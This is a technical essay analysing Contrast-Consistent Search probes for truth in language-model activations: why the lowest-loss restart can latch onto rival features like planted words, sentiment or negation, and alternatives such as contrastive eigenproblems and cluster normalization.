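The caveat partly applies to linear probes. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a linear probe can only approach a loss of zero. The probe also has to give opposite outputs to two texts that contain the same question. A direction that encodes only whether the question contains a number gives both texts the same score, which the consistency term penalizes. A low-loss probe for this property needs a direction that encodes the property and the last word (Yes or No) together, positive for "number, Yes" and "no number, No" and negative for the other two combinations.

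With enough dimensions, such a direction exists for any property at all. The following derivation is new here and doesn't come from the paper. Write $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the centred activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts of question $i$. Centring means that the $u_i$ add up to zero and so do the $v_i$. Let $s_i$ be +1 where the wanted answer is "Yes" and −1 where it is "No", and suppose that both occur, $n_+$ and $n_-$ times. Set $m_i = 1/n_+$ for the first group and $m_i = 1/n_-$ for the second, so that the products $s_i m_i$ add up to zero. The goal is a $\theta$ with

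$$\theta^\top u_i = s_i m_i, \qquad \theta^\top v_i = -s_i m_i \qquad \text{for every } i$$

1. Leave out the last question. The rest give $2(n-1)$ linear equations in $d$ unknown weights. If the activations are in general position, meaning here that these $2(n-1)$ lists are linearly independent, the equations have a solution. This requires $d \ge 2(n-1)$.
2. The last question then comes out right automatically. Because of the centring, $u_n$ is minus the sum of the other $u_i$, so $\theta^\top u_n = -\sum_{i<n} s_i m_i = s_n m_n$. The same reasoning works for $v_n$.
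3. Set the constant $b$ to zero and multiply $\theta$ by a number $c$. The outputs $\sigma(c\,s_i m_i)$ and $\sigma(-c\,s_i m_i)$ always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. The confidence term is $\sigma(-c\,m_i)^2$, which shrinks towards zero as $c$ grows.

Centring blocks only one sorting, the one that gives every question the same answer. A probe that confidently answered "Yes" to every question would need a positive average score on the "Yes" texts and a negative one on the "No" texts, but centring makes both averages equal $b$.

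The table applies the condition to three sizes of training set from the original experiments.

| Training pairs | Dimensions needed | UnifiedQA (1,024) | DeBERTa (1,536) | GPT-J (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (COPA, one wording) | 598 | enough | enough | enough |
| 600 (other datasets, one wording) | 1,198 | too few | enough | enough |
| 5,400 (about nine wordings together) | 10,798 | too few | too few | too few |

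Burns and colleagues pool the wordings by default, so their standard probes don't meet the condition. Farquhar and colleagues use a single wording, which makes the condition much easier to meet.

With too few dimensions, a linear classifier is no longer guaranteed to fit every labelling of the texts, but it may still fit many of them. For points scattered at random, it can usually fit an arbitrary labelling when there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. The 1,200 texts from 600 pairs are well under that limit in 1,024 dimensions, while the 10,800 texts from 5,400 pairs exceed it even in 4,096. These limits are rough because real activations aren't random points and the two texts of a pair resemble each other.

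A probe that fits random labels has overfitted. Its held-out loss would be high because random labels have no pattern that carries over to new questions. A more serious problem is a property other than truth that the language model represents in a form that reverses between the two texts of a pair. A probe for such a property doesn't need spare dimensions, can fit 5,400 pairs as easily as 600, and still has a low loss on new questions.

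### Why the wider margin gets the lower loss

If truth and some other property both have a suitable direction, and both losses can approach zero, the lowest-loss rule has to choose by how close each run has come when training stops. That depends on the margin. Suppose the weights have length 1 and the two texts of every pair get scores of $m$ and $-m$, in one order or the other. Then $m$ is the margin. With weights of length $w$ the scores become $wm$ and $-wm$, the consistency term is zero, and the loss is

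$$L = \sigma(-wm)^2$$

Suppose the truth direction has a margin of 1, the rival direction has a margin of 2, and both probes have weights of length 2. The truth probe's loss is $\sigma(-2)^2 = 0.0142$ and the rival's is $\sigma(-4)^2 = 0.0003$. Both probes are perfectly consistent and confident, but selecting the lowest loss picks the rival probe, whose loss is about 44 times lower.

The loss depends only on the product $wm$, so the truth probe could match the rival's loss by doubling its weights to length 4. With unlimited training and no weight decay, both losses would keep falling towards zero. In practice, training runs for a fixed number of epochs, often with some weight decay.

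Weight decay limits the truth probe more than its rival because the truth probe needs larger weights. If we simplify AdamW's weight decay to a penalty of 0.001 times the squared length of the weights, the truth probe settles at a length of about 2.8 with a CCS loss of 0.0030, while the rival settles at about 1.7 with a loss of 0.0009.

*OpenHalDet* uses its training labels to choose the sign of the probe's score, which corrects a reversed probe. This can't repair the error if the restart with the lowest loss found a direction unrelated to truth, because either sign then gives about 50% accuracy.

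Hard questions put truth at a further disadvantage. Suppose the language model can't distinguish true answers from false ones on 10% of the questions, so that the truth margin on those questions is zero and each adds 0.25 to the total loss. At weight length 2, the truth probe's average loss rises from 0.0142 to 0.038. A property that the model can detect directly from the text has no such hard cases, so its loss stays at 0.0003. The gap may therefore be widest on difficult questions, where people most want to use the method.

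A wide separation is not enough to give a rival direction a low loss if its scores are inconsistent. Suppose the rival's scores at weight length 1 are 3.5 and −0.5 on half the pairs and −3.5 and 0.5 on the other half. The two texts are as far apart as before, but their scores are no longer equal and opposite. At weight length 2 the average loss is 0.108, more than seven times that of the truth probe with a margin of 1. To have a lower loss than the truth probe, a rival must both separate the texts widely and give them roughly equal and opposite scores.

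### What each term contributes

The usual justification for the confidence term is only that it rules out a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. Schouten and Bloem tested this by training probes with one term of the loss removed. They used the symmetric form of the confidence term and the five datasets on which CCS had worked well.

They tried to rule out the useless probe in two other ways. It can arise because the weights shrink to zero, so one change fixed their length at 1. It can also arise because the weights point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary, so the other change removed all such directions beforehand. If the confidence term served only to prevent the useless probe, these changes should have made the term unnecessary.

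The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 74 ± 14 |
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
| amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 |
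| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 58 ± 7 |

Average accuracy falls from 95.6% to 93.8% without the consistency term, and to 65.4% without the confidence term. The two changes don't make up for the lost accuracy, either separately or together. They make almost no difference when applied to the full CCS loss.

The confidence term does well by itself partly because these probes can't satisfy it by classifying every statement as false. They have no constant $b$, and the activations are centred, so the scores average zero and can't all be strongly negative.

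The consistency term adds six points of accuracy on imdb, and on three of the datasets it removes a spread of four to nine points among seeds. But on all five datasets, the direction along which the pair differences vary most already separates true from false with 87% to 100% accuracy. This limits what the experiment can show about truth, because a term that led probes to whatever varies most would look like one that led them to truth.

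### Confidence and high-variance directions

Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations spread widely. A confident output needs a score far from zero, and if the length of the weights is fixed, the only way to get larger scores is to turn the weights towards those directions. The consistency term has no such effect. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, both texts score close to zero, so both outputs are close to 0.5 and add up to about 1 without representing anything.

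To check this they measured how much of a probe's direction lies within the first $K$ principal components of the activations:

$$\lambda^K(\theta) = \frac{\lVert V_{:K}\,\theta \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

Here $V_{:K}$ holds the $K$ directions of greatest variance, and the measure runs from 0, when none of the probe's direction lies in their span, to 1, when all of it does. On imdb, averaged over 30 seeds, probes trained on consistency alone had almost no overlap with the leading components, and probes trained on the full loss had more. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine of over 0.5 with the first component, far higher than a random direction would have.

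A short calculation suggests that the pull is strongest early in training. For small scores $a$ and $b$ on the two texts, $\sigma(a) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{4}$, so

$$L_{\text{consistency}} \approx \frac{(a+b)^2}{16}, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} \approx \frac14 + \frac{\min(a,b)}{4}$$

When scores are small, the confidence term falls in proportion to them, but the consistency term grows only with their square. With scores of 0.2 and −0.1, the confidence term is about 0.024 lower than it would be with scores of zero, while the consistency term is only 0.0006 higher. A run that starts with small scores can therefore reduce its loss fastest by spreading the texts apart, and the penalty for slight inconsistency comes later. By then the run may already be converging on a high-variance feature.

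Fry and colleagues found that the directions CCS reaches fit an objective with at least nine times as much weight on consistency as on separation. I think this is compatible with the ablation. Even a small weight on separation rules out directions where nothing varies, and those directions ruined the probes trained on consistency alone.

### When truth is the most salient difference

Favouring salient features does no harm if truth is the most salient one, and Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect that it is. Once centring has removed the effect of the last word, most of the remaining difference between the two texts of a pair should relate to truth. As evidence, they report that the top principal component is about as accurate as CCS and that CCS works with very little data.

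The results for T0 fit less well. The top component scores 65.3%, compared with 77.6% for CCS and 79.0% for bimodal salience search. T0's activations evidently contain a direction along which true and false statements form two clusters, but on some datasets they vary more along another direction.

Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the first principal component of the differences agree on more questions than two independent methods with the same accuracies would, and they take this as a sign that the consistency condition "does not do much". This evidence is weaker than it seems, because any two methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. Schouten and Bloem also report cases where the two methods' results differ. The table compares the accuracy of the first component with that of the best of the next four components and that of the median CCS run.

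| Dataset and token | First component | Best of the next four | Median CCS run |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons, period | 56% | 94% (fourth component) | 92% |
| cities, period | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% |
| amazon, period | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
| copa, answer | 54% | 71% (second) | 55% |
| rte, answer | 49% | 68% (second) | 50% |

In the first three rows, truth wasn't the most salient difference, but CCS still found it, and even the worst of the 30 runs scored at least 92%. The first component in those rows probably resembles the inconsistent rival in the margin example, where the texts lie far apart but their scores don't mirror each other, so the consistency term can rule it out.

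The loss can't rule out the leading feature on copa, which is the sentiment of the answers. One question asks for the likely effect of a scientist conducting an experiment. Along the top direction from Schouten and Bloem's closed-form method, the choice "She fabricated her data" scores 3.91 and "She validated her theory" scores −2.94. A probe with weights of length 1 in that direction would have a loss of about 0.003 on this pair. On a question about pushing the gas pedal, where neither answer is emotional, the scores are 0.04 and 0.33, and the loss would be about 0.27. These pairs are among the most and least extreme in the dataset, but enough pairs resemble the first for sentiment to have a lower average loss than truth.

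So the defence holds best for pairs that differ in little besides truth, and at a token where the model represents truth strongly. In Schouten and Bloem's tests, truth is the first component, or tied for first, on seven of nine datasets at the answer token, but it is first on only four at the period that follows. Burns and colleagues add that the model must actively evaluate whether the text is true, not just be able to, and they say it isn't clear when that happens. Truth can also be represented too faintly for unsupervised methods to find. With T5-11B on a topic-classification dataset, Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with labels could solve the task while every unsupervised method stayed near chance.

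Canavan and colleagues point out that the usual test datasets often contain no property more salient than truth. They tested methods on public statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated in the data. Every method's predictions matched leaning better than accuracy with prompts about leaning, and nearly all methods' predictions, including those of CCS, still did with prompts about accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even with prompts about sexual explicitness.

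They explain both results by salience, but they infer which feature is more salient from the same predictions that salience is supposed to explain. An independent test would use labels to find a direction for each feature, measure the margin along it, and check whether CCS finds the direction with the wider margin. The margin would have to include how nearly opposite the two texts' scores are, since the period-token results show that variance alone can wrongly predict which feature CCS finds.

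## Experiments in which runs learned something other than truth

Three groups have published experiments in which CCS gave coherent answers that had little to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues planted a distracting feature in the text. Schouten and Bloem found one that nobody had planted. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported very low losses with accuracies close to chance. Judging the lowest-loss rule requires knowing whether runs that learned a wrong feature had lower losses than runs that learned truth, but none of the three groups published losses for individual restarts.

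### Random words at the end of a film review

Farquhar and colleagues used three language models: Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B; T5-11B, one of the models from the original CCS paper; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training in following instructions. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Each probe's initial weight vector had a length close to 1, and training lasted 1,000 epochs, much as in the original procedure. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

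In one experiment, a random half of the film reviews ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Both texts in a pair had the same word, so a low-loss probe has to respond to the word and the answer together, for example by giving a high output for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed".

The Chinchilla probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones with the ordinary prompt, but adding the words reduced their accuracy at this to 50%, which is chance. A substantial number of runs instead predicted the planted word with 100% accuracy, and the others formed a separate group that predicted it less well. The paper plots the distribution but doesn't give a count.

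Choosing by loss couldn't have recovered the truth here, because no run seems to have found it. It isn't clear what the runs in the other group learned. If they failed to find any consistent feature, their losses would be high, and the lowest-loss rule would almost always return a probe that distinguishes "Banana" from "Shed". They may instead have learned a combination, such as "a positive review with 'Banana' or a negative one with 'Shed'". That would give 50% accuracy on both measures, and in principle its loss could be as low as either feature's.

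The results depended on the dataset and the model. Chinchilla probes gave roughly the same results on BoolQ as on film reviews. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick the right topic for a short text, some Chinchilla runs found truth and others found the planted word. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the planted words, but its CCS runs still fell into two groups, one of which followed the planted word.

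### A character's stated opinion

Another prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Her opinion followed the review and was "positive" for a random half of the reviews and "negative" for the rest. The text ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

The Chinchilla probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the review itself. The runs no longer fell into two groups, so almost any restart would have given Alice's opinion, whatever its loss. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same problem at every Chinchilla layer they tried. They also varied how often Alice repeats her view. One statement was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL required several. With five statements, the T5-FLAN-XXL runs were again more divided.

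Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the two opinion words in the text were the same, rather than representing Alice's opinion. Exactly one text in each pair contains a match, so a probe that detects matches can easily satisfy the consistency term.

### A character who is wrong only about companies

Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia again to test a subtler distraction. Half of the texts were about companies, and the rest covered thirteen other topics. Each prompt begins with three worked examples in which Alice names the topic of a text. In the altered version, she is an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, and the prompt states that she will do so again. The new question ends with "Alice says" and one of the two choices.

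Each probe's sign was chosen using only the questions that weren't about companies. A run that matches Alice's answers perfectly gets all of those questions right and all of the company questions wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. That figure would make it look like a failed run, even though it had learned to predict Alice's answers.

Almost half of the 50 Chinchilla runs predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. With 50 runs, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the underlying share could plausibly be between a third and 60%. Anywhere in that range, a batch of ten restarts would include both kinds of run over 98% of the time, so picking the run with the lowest loss would nearly always mean choosing between the two kinds.

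The near-even split between truth and Alice's opinion has appeared in only one of four models. T5-FLAN-XXL probes were accurate on both kinds of question. With either prompt, T5-11B probes were right on only about 60% of the non-company questions but did much better on the company ones, and Farquhar and colleagues think these probes had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reports a failed attempt to replicate the result on Mistral-7B, where most CCS probes were accurate in every setting.

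The Alice experiments can also be interpreted more favorably to CCS. If Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies, then a text ending in her wrong answer accurately reports what she says. If everyone copies Alice's opinion of a film, "I think it is positive" is arguably the right ending whenever she likes it. The probes may therefore have found what is true within the story. That wouldn't help someone who wanted to know the topic of the text, but it would make these runs less of a failure to find truth than the "Banana" runs.

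### A clue about which runs had the lower loss

Without losses, some indirect evidence comes from the top principal component of the pair differences, which Farquhar and colleagues calculated from the same activations. Directions that separate the two texts more widely tend to have a lower loss.

| Experiment with Chinchilla | What the CCS runs followed | What the top component followed |
|---|---|---|
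| Random words, film reviews | Many followed the planted word, none seems to have followed truth | Planted word |
| Random words, DBpedia | Some truth, some the planted word | Truth |
| Stated opinion, film reviews | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion |
| Wrong about companies, DBpedia | Just over half truth, the rest Alice | Truth |

In both DBpedia experiments, some runs followed truth and others followed a rival, while the top component followed truth. This is mildly encouraging for the lowest-loss rule, because it suggests that the truth runs had the wider separation and perhaps the lower loss. If so, the runs that followed the rival were stuck in a worse local minimum, which restarts are meant to avoid.

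The clue could be misleading, though, because the direction with the widest separation isn't always consistent, as in some of Schouten and Bloem's period-token tests. The final losses of the 50 runs in each DBpedia experiment would show which side the lowest-loss rule would have chosen.

### Losses near zero with accuracy near chance

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann investigated whether probes can detect what a language model believes. They trained CCS on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, using plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The statements came from two datasets, one of scientific facts and one about companies.

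The experiments covered a variety of methods and settings. Losses were consistently low, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57% across training runs. The paper doesn't give the number of random starts for CCS or mention keeping the run with the lowest loss.

Their paper gives figures for probes with a hidden layer of 100 units between the activations and the output. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version they posted on the forum LessWrong, adds a range for linear probes.

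| Probe | Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Hidden layer | 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Hidden layer | 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| Linear | 52, 56 and 60 | 0.002 to 0.004 | 53% to 56% | not given | not given |

These losses are 15 to 100 times lower than the best constant probe's loss of 0.20, so anyone relying on the loss would have thought training had gone very well.

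At layers 56 and 60, the hidden-layer probes had learned to detect the word "not". Their average output was nearly 1 for plain statements and nearly 0 for negated ones. Accuracy stayed near 50% because only about half of the plain statements are true.

Normalization is supposed to stop a probe from separating plain from negated statements, and for linear probes it did. A note in the 2024 journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* credits Daniel Filan with pointing this out. The linear probes reached low losses along other directions, which the note doesn't identify and which were uncorrelated with truth. A probe with a hidden layer can also use differences in shape between two groups of activations that have the same mean and spread.

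The probes may not have learned any identifiable feature. LLaMA 30b has 6,656 activations per token. By the condition derived in the previous section, that is enough for a linear probe to fit any sorting of up to 3,329 pairs, if the activations are in general position. The two datasets together contain at most 2,580 statements, because they belong to a collection of 6,084 statements in six sets of at least 876 each. A linear probe could therefore get close to zero loss on a random sorting of its training pairs. The paper doesn't specify whether its losses come from training pairs or new ones.

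Among the three hidden-layer probes, lower loss goes with higher accuracy, so the lowest-loss rule would pick the most accurate one. This is very weak support for the rule, because three probes would be in this order by chance one time in six, and these probes come from different layers rather than different restarts. The probe it picks is also only 57% accurate and mostly detects negation.

An accurate run may not have been possible. Burns and colleagues say that CCS relies on a direction in the activations that separates true from false well, and that a probe trained with labels would be accurate if such a direction existed. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with labels on the same three layers. After training on other topics, these probes got 81% to 83% of the scientific facts right but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. Training on the facts themselves, along with some negated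 statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. LLaMA 30b may have represented truth differently for plain and negated statements, at least in those layers.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes are to blame, hypothesizing that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The choice of layers may also have mattered. The best layer for the 70-billion-parameter model in that paper was the 33rd, less than halfway through, while Levinstein and Herrmann used only layers near the end.

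If no accurate run was available in these experiments, their results can't count against the lowest-loss rule. They are still strong evidence against treating a low loss as a sign that the chosen run is accurate.

### Pleasant and unpleasant events in COPA

One question in COPA is why a smoke alarm went off, with "I lit a candle" and "I burnt my dinner" as the possible answers. Schouten and Bloem added nothing to these texts, but the best of their 30 CCS runs at the answer token was only 68% accurate.

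To find out why, they used their closed-form method, and two directions stood out from the rest. They identified the top one as sentiment by looking at the questions with the largest scores along it. For example, "I burnt my dinner" scored 3.06 and "I lit a candle" scored −2.18. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

The unpleasant answer is right in the smoke alarm example but often wrong in others. After a host serves dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" scores 3.23, although "His guests were gracious" is more sensible. The pleasant answer is the more sensible one in seven of the ten strongest examples listed. Over the whole dataset, the top direction is only 53% accurate, so pleasantness barely predicts the right answer.

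This suggests that choosing by CCS loss could pick the wrong run on COPA. For a probe with weights of length 1 along the top direction, the ten strongest examples would have an average CCS loss of about 0.01. A run that found this direction might well have a lower loss than one that found truth.

It isn't a direct test, however, because the closed-form method may rank directions differently from the CCS loss. The ten examples are also extreme, and the average loss on six weak examples from the same list would be about 0.22. The paper doesn't give enough scores along the second direction to calculate a loss for truth.

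Schouten and Bloem don't report what individual runs learned, so it is also unknown how many of the 30 followed sentiment. The runs' median accuracy of 55% could mean that they followed sentiment or that they overfitted COPA's few hundred questions. The published figures don't rule out that the 68% run had the lowest loss of the 30.

The label "sentiment" is based on reading examples, not on measurement. Someone could rate every COPA answer for pleasantness and check how well each run predicts the ratings, which would show how many runs followed sentiment. The final losses would then show whether the lowest-loss rule would have picked one of those runs.

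### Whether planted features are too artificial

A defender of CCS could object that real datasets don't end at random in "Banana" or "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues agree that such a drastic feature is unlikely in practice, and they call Alice's stated opinion "still rather artificial". The objection is strongest for the random words. CCS reads the activations of the last token, which in that experiment belongs to the planted word, so it would be hard to make a distraction more prominent.

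It applies much less to COPA, where the distracting feature came with the dataset. T5-11B on DBpedia is a similar case. Its probes mostly learned to tell companies from other topics even with the ordinary prompt, in which Alice answers everything correctly, though the researchers had made half of the texts about companies. The Chinchilla experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice counted how many runs followed the distracting feature and how many found truth, but neither of these cases includes such a count. The evidence that runs split between truth and a rival feature therefore comes from experiments with planted features, and nobody knows how the runs split in the cases where the rival occurred naturally.

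It is also unclear how often rivals to truth occur naturally. All 30 of Schouten and Bloem's runs were accurate on five of their nine datasets. They identified what the top direction tracks instead of truth on only one of the other four, COPA. Someone using CCS on simple factual statements may never encounter this problem.

The wording of a prompt can matter even when the prompt contains no rival opinion. Farquhar and colleagues found that Chinchilla's accuracy on TruthfulQA was poor with a plain question and answer. It improved when they added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, with or without a character called Professor Smith. The differences were less systematic in the other two models. A user without labels wouldn't know which wording to trust, and more restarts with a bad wording might not help.

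Levinstein and Herrmann suggest some natural rivals to truth that would be harder to notice than sentiment. One is "true and commonly believed". When a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation has this property. A probe for the property would therefore give both texts an output near 0, which the consistency term would penalize.

Their other example, "believed by most people", is more of a threat. If most people accept a statement, they reject its negation, so a probe that tracks popular belief can be consistent and confident on every pair. On questions with well-known answers it would be as accurate as a probe that tracks truth. The two probes would disagree about common misconceptions. A language model trained on human writing has seen the popular answers to these many times, and a run that follows popular belief could easily have the lower loss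 on them.

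## Alternatives to keeping the lowest-loss run

When a rival feature has a lower loss than truth, extra restarts only make the lowest-loss run more likely to be the wrong one. Alternatives are to use a method with no random start, change the data so that rival features are less prominent, or judge the restarts by something besides their training loss.

### The top principal component

The simplest method without a random start is to project each question's pair difference onto the top principal component of all the differences and classify the question by the sign of the result. The same data always give the same direction, but someone still has to decide which sign means "Yes".

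Burns and colleagues report averages of 70.1% for the top-component method and 71.2% for CCS, but the gap varies by model. CCS is ahead by 0.9 to 3.3 points on four of the five models and behind by 3.6 points on RoBERTa. When wrongly answered questions precede the real one, the top-component method's average barely changes, at 70.0%, although its score on UnifiedQA falls from 78.8% to 76.7% while CCS improves slightly.

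Scott Emmons argued in a 2023 post that most of CCS's accuracy comes from its contrast pairs. These averages support his claim. The top component scores 20.1 points above 50%, about 95% of CCS's 21.2-point gain, without the CCS loss, the optimizer or the ten restarts. If he is right, writing better pairs is a better use of limited time than training more probes.

The argument is weaker where truth isn't the most prominent difference within a pair, as on T0 and on three of Schouten and Bloem's datasets at the period token. The CCS loss helps in those cases, and a method without a random start needs a replacement for it.

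### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem keep the consistency requirement but state it in a form that has an exact solution. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the centred activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts of question $i$, and let $a_i = \theta^\top u_i$ and $b_i = \theta^\top v_i$ be their scores along a direction $\theta$ of length 1. Three sums describe the direction:

$$S = \sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2, \qquad D = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2, \qquad T = \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2)$$

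$S$ is zero if the two texts of every pair have equal and opposite scores. It is also small for directions along which the activations hardly vary, so Schouten and Bloem look for directions where $S$ is small relative to the total spread $T$.

The first version uses the difference between the two. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$S - T = 2\sum_i a_i b_i, \qquad D - T = -2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

so the direction with the lowest $S - T$ is also the one with the highest $D - T$. With $U$ and $V$ as the matrices whose rows are the $u_i$ and $v_i$,

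$$D - T = \theta^\top M\,\theta, \qquad M = -(U^\top V + V^\top U)$$

The best direction is the top eigenvector of $M$. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which here equals $D - T$. Standard software finds all the eigenvectors at once.

The second version divides by $T$ instead of subtracting it:

$$\lambda = \frac{D - T}{T}, \qquad M\theta = \lambda\,(U^\top U + V^\top V)\,\theta$$

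This $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 when every pair has exactly opposite scores, however small. Schouten and Bloem write the ratio as $S/T$, which equals $1 - \lambda$ and gives the same directions.

The top principal component maximizes $D$, which is $(D - T) + T$, so it favors a large total spread whether or not the scores are opposite. The table compares the criteria on the invented directions used earlier to explain margins. The first three numerical columns give the value for one pair, and the last gives the CCS loss with weights of length 2.

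| Direction | Scores in a pair | Top component, $D$ | Difference, $D-T$ | Ratio, $\lambda$ | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.0142 |
| Consistent rival | 2 and −2 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Inconsistent rival | 3.5 and −0.5 | 16 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.108 |

The difference version reduces the preference for large spread but doesn't remove it, since it still ranks the inconsistent rival above truth. The ratio version removes the preference but leaves truth and the consistent rival tied.

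Too little data can also cause a tie. If the activations are in general position and have at least $2(n-1)$ dimensions for $n$ pairs, $n-1$ independent directions have a ratio of exactly 1, and the ratio version has no basis for choosing among them. This may well happen with Llama-2-7b on COPA, since the model has 4,096 activations per token and the dataset has 500 questions.

The two versions usually do about as well as a typical CCS run. The next table shows Schouten and Bloem's results, with accuracy averaged over their nine datasets. The minimum, median and maximum come from 30 CCS runs on each dataset.

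| Token | CCS minimum | CCS median | CCS maximum | Top component | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 78.7% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| Period | 76.6% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 83.7% |

In the twelve cases where CCS restarts differ by five points or less, both versions score within two points of the median run. The top component does worse at the period token almost entirely because of comparisons, cities and amazon, where it is close to chance and the difference version scores 93% to 99%. Removing $T$ from the objective is enough to recover truth on those three datasets.

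Someone who uses CCS with ten restarts on one dataset could replace it with the top eigenvector and lose little accuracy. They would also get the same result every time, which makes experiments easier to repeat. But that result can still be wrong, as it is on COPA, where the top eigenvector follows sentiment.

### What the eigenvalues can reveal

Dropping restarts removes a warning sign, the disagreement among them, but the eigenvalues can partly replace it. If the pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem find this pattern on amazon. On COPA two eigenvalues stand out, and on snli they decline gradually. The eigenvalues are flatter on the datasets where CCS restarts are less reliable.

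There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues of $M$ are both equal to $\lambda$, with eigenvectors $t$ for truth and $s$ for sentiment. Then for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$M(\alpha t + \beta s) = \lambda(\alpha t + \beta s)$$

If the top two eigenvalues are equal, every mixture of the two directions is as good as either one alone. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal in practice, but when they are close, a slightly different sample of questions can rotate the top eigenvector by a large angle. CCS has a different objective, but its restarts could plausibly end up at different mixtures for the same reason.

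A user can check for this without labels by plotting the ten largest eigenvalues. If several are close together, the user can then read the questions with the most extreme scores along each eigenvector, which is how Schouten and Bloem recognized sentiment on COPA. They don't propose a cut-off for how close the eigenvalues must be, and nine datasets would be little evidence for one.

A single large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the direction represents truth, either. In the invented example above, the consistent rival has an eigenvalue four times that of truth, and the plot would look just as reassuring as the one for amazon. The check only detects competition between features of similar strength, so it would miss a rival much stronger than truth.

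Schouten and Bloem also deliberately use several eigenvectors. They write four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first eigenvector separates true statements from false ones, the second separates statements that name the right country from those that name the wrong one, and the third separates negated statements from the rest. The user gets a short list of candidate directions, but still needs to know something about the statements to identify them.

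### Cluster normalization

Another approach is to remove rival features before training anything. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* changes only the normalization step:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair. This keeps what the texts share, such as a planted word, and largely cancels what differs between them.
2. Group similar averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance.
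3. Within each group, normalize the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. Train CCS, or compute the top component, on the result.

To see why this can help, suppose half the film reviews end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". Along some direction, the "positive" text scores 3 higher than the "negative" text on average when the word is "Banana" and 3 lower when it is "Shed". Truth adds or subtracts 1. The overall average difference is zero, so ordinary centring changes nothing, and the planted word always determines the sign of the difference. If the clusters match the two words, subtracting each cluster's own average removes the 3 and the −3 and leaves only the 1 or −1 from truth.

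The table gives accuracies for the language model Mistral-7B. The CCS figures are averages over 50 probes, and the last column shows logistic regression trained with labels. CommonClaim is a set of true and false claims, many of which involve common misconceptions. The paper uses it with a plain prompt, with an instruction to read each claim literally, and with the same instruction given to a fictional professor.

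| Experiment | CCS | CCS, cluster-normalized | Top component | Top component, cluster-normalized | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Film reviews with a stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| CommonClaim, plain | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, literal | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, professor | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

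The 24-point gain on the random words is convincing. It applies to the average probe, so it doesn't depend on picking a good run, and the paper also reports improvements on five other language models. The test questions received only the ordinary normalization, so the direction the probes learned also works on activations that weren't clustered.

The result for stated opinions is harder to interpret, because removing the fictional reviewer Alice's opinion may not fully explain why CCS did better. Few of the ordinary Mistral-7B probes followed her opinion, even though most were near chance on the reviews, and the top component hardly improved. CommonClaim had no planted distraction to remove, and the choice of prompt still changed accuracy by ten points or more.

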